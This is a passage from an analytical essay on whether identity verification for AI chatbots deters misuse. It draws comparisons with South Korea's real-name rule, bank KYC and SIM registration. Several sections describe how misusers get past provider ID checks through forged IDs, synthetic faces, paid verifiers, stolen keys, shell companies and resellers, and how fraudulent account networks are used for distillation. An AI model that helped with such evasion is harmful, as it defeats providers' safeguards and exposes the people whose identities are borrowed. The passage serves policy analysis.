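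Much of this evidence comes from street policing, though, where a would-be thief can see the officer on the corner. Someone at a laptop has no such visible sign of the risk of getting caught. Kleck, Sever, Li and colleagues (2005), in *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, surveyed people in large American counties and found almost no relationship between the risk of punishment they perceived and the actual risk where they lived. If AI users are equally badly informed, a higher chance of being caught won't change their behaviour unless they notice it.

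A user who has just shown a passport for an ID check may think twice about asking for scam messages, even if the provider never calls the police. There is some evidence that such reminders work online. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas, Clayton and colleagues, 2019) examined a British police campaign that placed warnings beside search results for services that knock websites offline for a fee. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. However, the study compared two countries and was not an experiment, and the warnings were aimed largely at young people who may not have known they were about to commit a crime.

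Mark, who has a job and a lease in Cleveland, might react the same way. A worker in a Cambodian scam compound probably wouldn't, because his boss supplies the accounts and the local police may never come.

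## How do misusers get around identity checks?

A scam boss who needs accounts for his workers can get around an identity check in several ways, and the simplest is to avoid being asked for ID. In the acknowledgements of *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian mentions that a VPN still lets her use Claude from mainland China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it, without triggering an ID check. If a provider checks only the accounts that look suspicious, a misuser whose account looks ordinary can avoid the check without a false passport.

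Misusers who do get asked need somebody else's identity or somebody else's access. This affects whose name the police will find:

| Route | Whose name the provider has | What might still lead to the misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen document | An innocent person's | The selfie, if the misuser posed for it |
| Forged document | Nobody's, or that of someone whose details the forger copied | The selfie, again |
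| Synthetic face with a stolen document | An innocent person's | Device and payment data |
| Person paid to verify | The recruit's | Messages and payments between recruit and broker |
| Stolen API key or login | The customer who lost it | Logs showing where the thief used it |
| Shell organisation | A director's, perhaps a hired one | Company registration, contracts, bank account |
| Reseller | The reseller's, or that of someone whose account it uses | The reseller's own logs and payment records |

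### Forged documents and synthetic faces

A misuser who uses a forged ID but takes the selfie himself gives the provider a picture of his own face under a false name. The police may be unable to identify him from it, but the provider could recognise him the next time he signs up. A synthetic face, which software generates or lays over live video, removes the risk of being recognised.

Qian writes that AI tools have produced fake IDs and faces good enough to pass checks on major platforms, but she doesn't say how often they succeed. The Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026) reports that people on Chinese-language forums complain about the quality of AI-made IDs and warn that the sites selling them may be collecting customers' photographs.

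Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, rejected more than 27 million selfies as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, across customers in many industries. According to SecurityLab, 76.5% of these attempts involved no AI-generated images. Older tricks therefore seem more common than AI fakes, although the best AI fakes may be missing from the count because they passed.

The 27 million figure counts only the fakes that Persona caught, so it can't be used alone to work out a failure rate. Persona would have missed 10% of fakes if another 3 million got through, and half if another 27 million did. To measure the failure rate, a tester would have to submit known fakes and count how many passed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a test of its own checks.

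### People who verify accounts for money

It may be simpler to pay someone with a genuine ID. Better forgery detection won't help against this, since nothing is forged.

For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed people who do this work. One of them, a 24-year-old using the pseudonym Victoria, answered an offer on X. Brokers gave her an email address and a payment card, which she used to open a Claude account and buy a subscription. She earned about $1 and never learned who would use the account. A student called Azwa recruited about 20 people, who earned about $2 for each job. Some devices triggered a face check, and the job ended if the recruit failed it.

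If someone used one of these accounts for fraud, police might trace it to a person like Victoria. She could show them a group chat with brokers she had never met.

One broker told Cheng that he used mostly the same people overseas who had been passing identity checks for his cryptocurrency customers. In Russia, Life.ru (2026) relays a Telegram channel's report that brokers recruit Tajik, Kyrgyz and Uzbek workers at building sites and other workplaces. The Hong Kong news site HK01 (2026) found advertisements for ready-made Claude accounts registered by Indonesians.

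| What the buyer gets | Asking price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Help with Claude's ID check, cheapest offer on a price-tracking site | 65 yuan (about $10) | Cheng |
| ID check as an extra on a rented Claude account | $20 | Cheng |
| ID check with a Central Asian worker's papers | 4,000–5,000 roubles | Life.ru |
| Account registered by an Indonesian | 350–2,400 yuan (about $50–360), depending on the subscription | HK01 |

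These are advertised prices, and buyers don't always get what they pay for. One seller, who offered no refund, warned that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed the check. Cheng also describes an AI researcher who paid about $190 for an account but could never log in because someone had already changed the password. The founder of a small Chinese software company told Cheng he had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans.

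By the earlier break-even formula, a $20 check adds $4 to the cost of each misuse if one misuse in five leads to a ban. If Anthropic bans half of the accounts as soon as they pass the check, the buyer needs two on average to get one that works, and the added cost rises to $8 per misuse. A fraudster who makes $50 from each misuse would still continue.

### Stolen keys and shell companies

Someone with a stolen API key can skip identity checks, because the key's owner has already passed any the provider required. The Storm-2139 group allegedly used stolen keys this way. Okta, which sells login and sign-up software, recommends replacing permanent keys with access tokens that expire quickly. This would probably protect against key theft better than checking the customer's passport again, because a thief would have less time to use or sell a stolen token.

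A shell company can get around checks on organisations. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* relays a South Korean newspaper's report that resellers have created companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. The evidence is second-hand, but the method is plausible because a provider can confirm that a company exists and that its representative is a real person without knowing what the company will do with the access.

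Shell companies leave a paper trail. Somebody has to register the company, sign the contract and pay the bills, so police may be able to trace the payments to the owner. The owner can make this harder by registering the company in a country where the police are unlikely to help.

### Resellers

Many users never open an account with the AI provider. They buy access from a reseller, which passes their requests through its own accounts and sends back the answers. Chinese developers call these services "transfer stations". According to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one office building in Beijing said six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude.

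Qian describes the customers as mostly students, academics, programmers and hobbyists, who often pay 70–90% less than the official price. If one of them is a criminal, Anthropic sees only the reseller's account and internet address, and the criminal's requests are mixed in with everyone else's.

But the reseller can see every prompt and answer. Some Chinese developers say that resellers make their real profit by selling these logs, though Qian couldn't verify how common this is. Resellers may therefore hold better evidence than the AI company, especially if customers pay through WeChat or Alipay, because Chinese police could probably trace those payments. An American detective would have a much harder time getting that evidence.

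Okta found more than half a dozen services selling cheap access to AI on underground forums and messaging platforms. One of them, Poison Claude, charged 5–15% of the official price and accepted cryptocurrency. Its operators explained on their website that they used accounts with free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon was giving new cloud customers. They accidentally revealed that they had 881 customers, 872 of them active. A similar service had fewer than 1,000. Okta thinks fraudulent sign-ups probably supplied the accounts, but it doesn't report whether any had passed an ID check.

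Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys at sign-up. A passkey is a login credential stored on a device, which is hard for bots to create in bulk. Okta sells this technology, but it concedes that passkeys won't stop a determined human from opening an account.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unofficial services, reports "identity verification failures in 45.83% of fingerprint tests". This refers to the AI model's identity, not the customer's. The researchers wanted to see whether customers got the model they had paid for, so they asked each service a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. A service failed if its answers looked most like a different model's.

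Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial services by searching code published with research papers, but they tested only three popular ones (Qian's article wrongly says they audited all 17). They tested eight models at each service, and 11 of the 24 tests failed. In a trial where they knew the right answers, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11 failures. The tests took place between September and December 2025 and didn't include Claude.

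According to the study's background research, individuals who didn't clearly disclose who they were ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. Police who traced a request to one of these services might find an abandoned website.

### What 24,000 fraudulent accounts can tell us

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic says the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. These are allegations by a competitor of all three companies.

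One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic writes that when it bans one account, "a new one takes its place."

Suppose Anthropic bans 100 accounts a day from a network of 20,000. If the network can't replace them, it will be gone in 200 days. If it opens 100 new accounts a day, it will stay the same size, and the bans will only cost it the price of 100 accounts a day. To shrink the network, Anthropic has to ban accounts faster than the network can open them, or find thousands at once through something they share.

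Anthropic linked the accounts through shared internet addresses, payment methods and patterns of activity. It says it traced some of them to specific DeepSeek researchers, and it doesn't mention using anyone's passport to link or trace the accounts.

The figures don't show that ID checks fail. Anthropic started asking some Claude users for ID only in April, two months after it published the figures, and doesn't say that any of the 24,000 accounts had passed a check. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) covers a similar accusation in September, involving thousands of fraudulent accounts. The new checks may not have stopped the practice, but the accounts could also predate them.

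ID checks could make large networks much harder to run if each person could verify only one account. A network of 20,000 accounts would then need 20,000 people, and finding them would take about 1,000 recruiters as successful as Azwa. At $20 per check, the network would cost $400,000. A big AI company could afford that, but it would also have to keep 20,000 people quiet. The limit would work only if the provider checked every account and noticed when the same person came back.

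### Does evasion leave someone to prosecute?

Supporters of ID checks can reply that evading them still costs money, can involve further crimes, and brings in intermediaries whom police can arrest.

Asking a chatbot to write a scam message usually isn't a crime in itself, but forging a passport or using a stolen one to pass an identity check usually is. A prosecutor who can't prove that a suspect meant to send the messages may still be able to prove that he used a forged or stolen passport. But using one also makes it harder for the police to find him.

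Intermediaries are sometimes easy to find. The Claude sellers in Indonesia advertised under nicknames on social media and posted pictures of their travels. Cheng, a journalist, matched one of the pictures to a restaurant in Sumatra, and the police could probably do the same.

It's less clear that the police would want to. Anthropic's terms forbid unauthorised resale, but breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily a crime. Qian says that unregistered AI services are illegal in China, but that most transfer stations go unpunished. The larger ones face more risk, he says. When Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, Cloudflare put a phishing warning on Poison Claude's main website but declined to act against the address that handled customers' requests.

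The recruits are the easiest people to prosecute because their names and faces are on file. They are also the poorest people involved and may not know what the accounts are for. Qian warns that brokers could resell the recruits' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving them to explain someone else's debts. Police who measure success by arrests might be tempted to start with the recruits.

### Which misusers would ID checks stop?

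Identity checks are most likely to stop impulsive people. Someone who loses an account after a violent outburst probably has only their own ID and doesn't know a broker. Help with an ID check can cost as little as a pizza, but they would have to find a seller, trust a stranger with their money and wait. Many would give up or calm down first, although some would switch to another chatbot. Checks would do less against someone who has spent months planning an attack and has time to look for a way around them.

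The effect on small-scale fraudsters is harder to predict. A check that costs $10 or $20 would drive out those who make very little, and the unreliable market would deter some of the rest, because they could lose their account and their money on the same day. A fraudster who steals $18,000 from one victim would treat a few failed accounts as an ordinary expense. But even he might carelessly use his own passport, which would give the police his name.

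Organised groups can spread the cost of getting past identity checks over many victims and give one member the job of finding accounts. The checks might limit how many accounts a group can run, which would probably hurt a spam operation that needs thousands of accounts more than a gang that needs five.

Identity checks are least likely to stop state-backed teams, which can pay recruits, set up convincing companies and steal keys. A government can also issue a genuine passport in a false name. These teams may not need to do all this. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese military researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own AI systems.

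## What happened when other services required real identities?

AI companies began asking users for ID only recently, and none appears to have published figures on whether misuse fell afterwards. Other businesses have much longer experience with identity checks. South Korea made its largest websites verify everyone who posted a comment, banks almost everywhere have to identify their customers, and many countries require ID to buy a SIM card.

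### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea passed its real-name rule after a series of celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012). From July 2007, portals with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000 had to verify the identity of anyone who posted on their public message boards. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153, according to a 2012 ruling by the Constitutional Court of Korea.

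Users could still post under a nickname, but the website had to verify their identity. It usually did this through a credit-rating agency, which checked details such as the user's name and resident registration number (a national ID number). The website had to keep the information until six months after the post came down. An AI company that verified all its users would be in much the same position, since it would know their names but the public wouldn't.

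*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) counted posts containing any of 34 swear words on two forums, one that let people use nicknames and one that had always displayed real names. It compared the 60 days before and after the rule took effect, and made the same comparison for the previous summer.

| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
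|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no rule yet) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no rule yet) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points over the same weeks of 2006. If it would have risen by 0.73 points again without the rule, the rule kept swear words out of about 2.2% of posts. But swearing on the real-name forum (bottom row) fell by 1.71 points in 2006, before the rule existed, so a drop of this size can happen without the rule.

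It's also unclear who changed their behaviour. Across the whole nickname forum, the fall in swearing came mainly from people who posted a lot. But Cho and Kim found that, among individuals who had sworn before the rule, occasional posters became less likely to swear again and heavy posters became more likely to. Some of the overall fall may therefore come from a change in who was posting.

Cho and Kim mention in a footnote that most large Korean websites already verified people at sign-up, so existing members didn't have to do anything new and the rule gave the websites no new information about them. If those members swore less, it was probably because the publicity reminded them that the police could find them.

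Other evidence is less favourable. Poynter (2012) relays a report that a study by the Korea Communications Commission, which was in charge of the rule, found malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. If that means percentage points, it isn't far from Cho and Kim's result, but if it means 0.9% of the previous number of malicious comments, the rule barely reduced them.

*The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) covers 13,219 comments posted on 26 news sites in the two weeks before the April 2012 election. By then the government had announced that it would drop the rule, and only five of the sites still enforced it. On those five, 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on the other 21.

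This doesn't show that verification makes people ruder. People who left ten or more comments wrote 48% of the comments on the five sites and 21% elsewhere. Cho and Kwon still found a gap after adjusting for how much people wrote, but the five newspapers may differ from the 21 others in many other ways, such as how angry their readers were about the election.

They also found less abuse from people who logged in through a social-media account (10.7%) than from people who didn't (17.0%). Readers could click through to the commenter's profile, and commenters may have worried more about what their friends would think than about what a website had on file. That social pressure wouldn't affect someone using a chatbot in private.

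### The breach and the court ruling

In July 2011 hackers reportedly stole the personal details of 35 million people, equivalent to about 70% of South Korea's population, from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the real-name rule made the breach worse. The rule wasn't solely to blame, because many large sites had collected registration numbers before it existed, but it required them to keep holding identity data.

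The breach also weakened the checks. If a website accepts a name and a matching registration number as proof of identity, anyone with the stolen list can pass as somebody else. Also requiring a live selfie would make this harder.

In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It accepted that preventing defamation and abuse was a legitimate aim and that verification was a suitable way to pursue it. It objected to the rule for several reasons:

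- Police could already trace most people through IP addresses and other evidence, and someone using another person's identity could defeat both methods.
- The regulator's own research didn't show a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts.
- Korean users could move to foreign sites or to social networks, which the rule didn't cover.
- Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't post at all.
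- Websites had to hold personal data for long periods, which increased the risk of leaks and misuse.
- People who didn't know exactly what was illegal might keep quiet to be safe.

The number of comments fell at first, at least in some places. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* reports a clear short-term drop on the portal Daum. On the nickname forum that Cho and Kim studied, posts fell from 462 a day in the three weeks before the rule to 388 a day in the three weeks after, but later rose well above their old level. Cho and Kim think political events influenced this more than the rule did.

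The court has ruled both ways on identity checks. In 2021 it struck down a similar rule for news sites during election campaigns, according to Election Judgments' *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). A year later it voted five to four to uphold checks on message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

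The Korean rule applied to what people published. Someone who was defamed could see the comment and complain, and the police could then ask the website for the commenter's name. Nobody outside the AI company normally sees a prompt, so there's no victim to complain until the user uses the answer.

### Shell companies and stolen money

KYC rules require a bank to identify its customers and monitor their accounts. The bank must also find out who really owns a corporate customer, understand what the account is for, and report unexplained suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence unit, the national office that collects such reports (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025, *Tracking financial crime through code and law*).

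The best test of whether businesses follow these rules is an experiment on firms that set up companies for other people. A shell company with no traceable owner is useful to criminals because it can open a bank account and hold money in its own name. International standards therefore require that every company be traceable to its real owner.

In 2010 and 2011 researchers invented 21 consultants from different countries and used their names to email 3,773 of these firms, 1,785 of them in the United States. They made 7,146 approaches in all. Each email asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the firm needed. The researchers varied the customer's nationality and other signs of risk at random, so that they could see how the firms reacted. A reply counted as compliant mainly if the firm asked for government photo ID, according to Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does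 Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*

The results were poor. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, report that 48% of the replies didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. If those rates held for every firm, a criminal who emailed one after another would need fewer than five replies, on average, to find one that wanted no documents:

1 / 0.22 ≈ 4.5

Firms in tax havens did better than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This may be because other governments had spent years pressing the tax havens to tighten their laws.

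In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) found that mentioning international law to firms had no significant effect on their compliance. When the customer looked like a corruption risk, fewer firms replied, but compliance also fell. Firms also complied less when a customer offered to pay extra.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 6,000 firms. Many countries had tightened their rules in the meantime, but compliance didn't seem to have improved and may have worsened.

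These firms aren't banks, and many countries don't regulate them. The experiment also tested only whether they asked for ID, so we don't know how many would have spotted a forged one. Still, the result is a bad sign for AI services that sell through resellers. If OpenAI and Anthropic checked everyone perfectly but one reseller in five asked for nothing, someone planning to misuse AI would only need to message a few resellers to find one that didn't check.

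Estimates of how much criminal money authorities recover are even more discouraging. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seize or freeze well below 1% of laundered money, and probably around 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. Ronald Pol, a researcher and strong critic of the anti-money-laundering system, argued in 2020 that it recovered less than 0.1% of criminal money, and that businesses spent over a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recovered.

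Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so these percentages are uncertain. If governments recover $3 billion a year, that's 0.2% of $1.5 trillion but 2% of $150 billion. The recovery rate also doesn't measure KYC's other aims. Defenders of KYC can point out that bank records help convict people whose money has already gone, and that the checks may deter some criminals from ever trying to use a bank.

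David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, also had doubts about the system. Findley and colleagues quote him as saying of banks' preventive measures, "There's a 100% failure rate". He complained that checks often became a box-ticking exercise.

### How a customer could live at Buckingham Palace

In July 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the app-based bank Monzo £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime. Customers had opened accounts using addresses such as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office.

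According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Monzo compared customers' selfie videos with a government photo ID. But in early 2019 it stopped requiring customers to pass an address check, because it had concluded that the check was a poor guide to who was a criminal. About 20% of its existing customers had failed the check, compared with 47% of those it considered higher-risk. Failing was therefore a useful warning sign, though many honest people failed too.

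Monzo continued to collect customers' addresses but made little use of them. It accepted only UK postcodes, but customers could enter one with a foreign address. By May 2020, Monzo no longer trusted its count of customers living in Britain.

The most relevant finding for AI companies is that some customers Monzo had removed were able to return. An independent reviewer found 4,213 active customers whom Monzo had signed up more than once, including 36 it had signed up more than four times. The reviewer gave two examples of customers whom Monzo had removed over financial crime but who had active accounts again, rated "No Risk Identified". Monzo had told the regulator that it had controls to catch such people. Its own review later found that the staff who checked possible duplicates by hand were prone to error.

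A company can have a customer's passport and face on file, ban them, and still let them back in. OpenAI may have made a similar mistake with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, if it already held enough data to link that account to the first.

Monzo also didn't ask customers about their jobs or what they wanted the account for, which made it hard to tell whether a payment was unusual. In the first half of 2019, its staff closed 45% of alerts about suspicious transactions as "Undecided". The reviewer examined 30 alerts that Monzo hadn't taken further and disagreed with its handling of 14.

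An AI company has the same difficulty when someone asks for code that breaks into a computer, because a passport doesn't show whether they test security for a living.

Monzo has since improved its controls, and the regulator lifted its restrictions in February 2025. From July 2027, EU rules will require banks to update customers' details more often, at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else (Halkina, 2026, *Know your customer without asking too much*). Halkina, who works in the identity-verification industry, warns that these requests can look just like scammers' messages. Customers used to uploading a passport whenever their bank asks may also send it to a scammer.

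### SIM cards

Mexico started registering mobile phone users in 2009, largely because criminals were using prepaid phones for extortion and kidnapping. It repealed the scheme about three years later. According to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, the number of extortion calls recorded each day rose 40% between 2009 and 2010, and kidnappings rose 8%.

These figures show that the register didn't solve the problem, but they don't show that it made things worse. Violence between drug gangs was increasing across Mexico at the time, and extortion might have risen faster without registration. A better study would have compared similar places that introduced registration at different times.

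The arguments for repealing phone registration are more convincing than the statistics. A kidnapper could use a stolen phone, a foreign SIM card or one registered to somebody else, and operators relied on thousands of small shops that couldn't check what customers told them. Police who trusted the register might arrest the owner of a stolen phone instead of the kidnapper.

In a 2016 review, the GSMA said there was no empirical evidence that compulsory SIM card registration reduced crime. Its members pay for registration, so they have a reason to be sceptical, and a lack of good studies doesn't prove that registration has no effect.

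Governments still try to make phone users register their identities. In 2021 Mexico passed a law creating a new register of mobile phone users that would include biometric data, but its Supreme Court struck down the law the next year. Mexico began requiring registration again in January 2026. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which had rejected the real-name rule for websites, upheld identity checks for phone contracts, according to CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law. Korean operators must check proof of identity through a system designed to prevent illegal contracts.

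Even a well-run SIM register gives police only the name registered to a phone number. The operator doesn't have to monitor calls for extortion, so someone else has to report the crime first. An AI company that scanned everyone's passport but never looked at their chats would also need someone else to report misuse. SIM registration can still help AI companies indirectly, as it does in China, where a phone number is enough to trace a chatbot user.

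### When does a name help?

None of these examples proves that identification reduces serious crime. They suggest that a verified name is of little use without a clearly defined offence, a duty that covers competing providers, monitoring after sign-up, and an authority that acts on reports.

| | Korean websites | Banks | SIM cards | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear offence | Partly, as users were unsure what was illegal | Yes, mainly fraud and money laundering | No particular offence | Yes for child abuse images, but often not for other prompts |
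| Duty shared by providers | Large Korean sites only | Nearly all banks, but not every firm that sets up companies | Usually every operator in the country | Broad in China, but no federal duty in the US |
| Monitoring after sign-up | Not part of the rule | Required | Not part of registration | Done by the large providers, mostly by choice |
| Authority that acts on reports | Police, after a complaint | Financial intelligence unit, which may pass cases to the police | Police, after a crime | A clearing house for child abuse reports, otherwise the police case by case |

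AI companies come closest to meeting these conditions when users upload child abuse images, and a verified name would fit easily into the existing system for reporting those images. For fraud and hacking, the big AI companies have monitoring but little else that the conditions require.

Monzo's experience shows the value of sharing fraud records between companies. Members of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service, can look up people other members have flagged. In August 2018, Monzo checked a random sample of 69,685 customers against the Cifas database and found that about 6,100 of them (8.72%) matched. It didn't start using the database to screen applicants until July 2020. Monzo later acknowledged that if it had joined earlier, many of the people it had to remove could not have opened accounts.

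AI companies don't appear to have a general database like this for banned users, so someone banned from ChatGPT can use the same genuine passport to sign up for Claude. A shared list would prevent this, but it would also spread mistakes. A novelist wrongly banned by one company for researching a poisoning could lose access to all of them. Companies would need to agree on what counts as serious misuse, and wrongly banned users would need a way to appeal.

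### Why payments leave clearer evidence than prompts

Suppose the retired teacher from the earlier example sends $18,000 to an account that Mark controls. Her bank's records show the amount, the time and the account that received the money. Mark's bank has a matching record, and both banks had to identify their customers. When the teacher says she was tricked, the police can start with the payment and look for the people connected to it.

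The payment is also part of the crime, because it's how Mark gets her money. If he moves the money through five more accounts, each transfer creates another record, and each bank has a chance to notice that a customer who normally receives $2,000 a month has just received $18,000 and sent it abroad.

Mark's chat log shows only that somebody asked for the scam messages. It doesn't show whether he sent any, since he could copy them into a program the AI company can't see. The log also doesn't contain the teacher's name, so the company can't contact the victim.

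Payments can be ambiguous too. Launderers try to make each transfer look like rent or wages, and Monzo's staff often couldn't decide whether a transfer was legitimate. A conversation can be much clearer than a payment if the user names the person he wants to hurt and explains why, whereas his bank might see only that he bought a knife.

But most fraudsters have no reason to explain themselves to a chatbot. They can ask for a polite message that appears to come from a bank, then leave. A bank that becomes suspicious in time may be able to freeze the money, but an AI company can't take back an answer that Mark has already copied.

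## What does verification cost other users, and can banned people be blocked without names?

A chatbot provider that wants to enforce its bans has to check everyone's identity, which exposes all users to risk even though most will never misuse the chatbot. South Korea's 2011 data breach showed how serious that risk can be. The provider could avoid much of the harm if it could recognise a banned person without learning who they are, a problem cryptographers have worked on since the 1980s.

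### Private questions under a legal name

A woman might ask a chatbot whether her husband's behaviour counts as abuse and how she could leave without him finding out. If she signed up with a spare email address, anyone who got hold of the log would have to work out who she was. If she had passed an ID check, a hacker or a curious employee might find her legal name on the same account. American investigators could also get that name with a subpoena, whether they were looking for a fraudster or for someone who had asked about a medical treatment that her state has banned.

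The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, makes its fullest civil-liberties case against age checks. EFF (2026) opposes every law that makes them compulsory because it thinks such laws enable government censorship and make it harder to read and speak online. In a December 2025 article, EFF argues that a shop assistant's quick glance at a card has no online equivalent, because uploading an ID may leave a lasting record of the visit. It also warns that face-scanning systems could easily be repurposed for tracking.

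Some of this doesn't apply to AI companies, because a private company that decides to check its own customers isn't a government censor. But EFF's point about records applies even more strongly to chatbots. An age check on a website may show that someone visited, while a chatbot account can contain months of what they typed.

Some evidence suggests that people hold back when they think somebody is watching. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was monitoring. Penney's *Chilling Effects* tested whether people then read less about sensitive subjects on Wikipedia. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* explains that the study used monthly views of articles on 48 topics from a Department of Homeland Security list. Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports in a 2016 summary, also titled *Chilling Effects*,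 that views fell by nearly 30%.

Readership fell more steeply for topics that survey respondents considered especially private, which fits fear better than a loss of interest in terrorism that summer. Penney couldn't randomly choose who heard about Snowden, so the study can't rule out every other cause. It also doesn't show how an ID check would affect chatbot use. People who had to show ID might be more cautious than Wikipedia's readers, who didn't, or they might find the chatbot too useful to give up.

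Having shown a passport might deter a scammer, but it could also stop someone else from asking about suicidal thoughts or a drug they have taken. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask a chatbot about poisons and 100 of them mean harm. If ID checks deter 30% of both groups, they stop 30 people who mean harm and 29,970 who don't, such as novelists, students and worried parents.

### Where the ID photographs end up

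In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had compromised 5CA, a company that handled some of its customer support. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the intruder wanted a ransom and may have seen photos of the government IDs of about 70,000 users. Other data at risk included names, email and IP addresses, messages to support staff, and the last four digits of payment cards.

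SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos. That would match Discord's count only if the affected users had sent about 29 photos each on average. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to extort Discord, and Discord had a reason to give a cautious count because it had just lost its users' IDs.

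5CA had the photos because it reviewed appeals about users' ages, so some of the victims had probably sent an ID only to challenge a decision. An AI company that uses ID checks for appeals, as Anthropic's spokesperson described in June 2026, also accumulates users' IDs. Discord stressed that the breach was at its contractor, but that doesn't help people whose passports are now in a criminal's possession.

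In February 2026, researchers found code from Persona, which OpenAI and Anthropic use, on the open internet. Gioino (2026) reports that nearly 2,500 files were accessible at an address authorised for US government use. The files showed that the software could compare faces with watchlists and check people against lists of politically exposed persons, such as officials whom banks treat as a corruption risk.

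In *the watchers, pt. 2*, vmfunc, one of the researchers, counts 269 checks and claims that the code covered face databases and reports of suspicious activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office. Persona replied that the exposed system was an isolated test environment containing no personal data, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Persona also said that no customer uses all 269 checks and that it doesn't work with any federal agency.

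Banks have to file such reports, so a tool for filing them wouldn't be surprising in software sold to banks. These accounts do show that a user who uploads a driving licence to access a chatbot has very little idea what the software could do with it, though none shows that anyone's ID leaked.

A provider can limit the damage from a breach by deleting images quickly. If it checks a million people a year and keeps each person's images for 30 days, a thief will find about 82,000 people's images. If it keeps them for three years, the thief will find 3 million people's images. The provider still needs a way to recognise banned users after it deletes their images. It could keep a scrambled version of each passport number, but there are few enough possible numbers that a thief could scramble all of them and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the scrambling would prevent this unless the thief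 also stole the key.

### People the checks shut out

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank data reported by eTrade for all, a development partnership. The figure was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017, though one of the World Bank's own dataset pages still gives about 850 million. Many of the people without proof of identity are children whose births were never registered, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*, which also reports that close to 3 billion people lack access to digital ID.

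Probably far fewer than 800 million people would lose access to a chatbot, since many of the 800 million are young children or have no internet connection. But the World Bank's count leaves out people whose ID the provider won't accept, such as the Polish developer whose documents existed only on a phone.

Even an accepted document doesn't guarantee access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a Californian customer called Mike writes that Persona confirmed his ID on 8 August 2025, but OpenAI still wouldn't let him use its advanced models. He says OpenAI gave no reason and didn't let him try again, and that his projects stopped.

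This is one side of the story, and OpenAI may have had a good reason it chose not to give. The same goes for Anthropic and the user in New Zealand who lost a Claude account right after verifying. But when a company won't explain its decisions, its mistakes are very hard to prove.

Mike wrote that he was switching to OpenAI's competitors, which might not be possible if providers shared a list of banned people. Suppose that 1% of the 690,000 accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2025, or 6,900 accounts, were banned by mistake. If those bans applied at every provider, some of the owners would be unable to do their work.

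### The case for checking only some people

Anthropic justifies its identity checks on its help page by saying that a company should "be responsible with powerful technology by knowing who is using it", as quoted in Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic wants to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet its legal obligations, and that it says the checks apply only to "a few use cases". Anthropic also promises not to train its models on the verification data. Some users still called the checks a dealbreaker and said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

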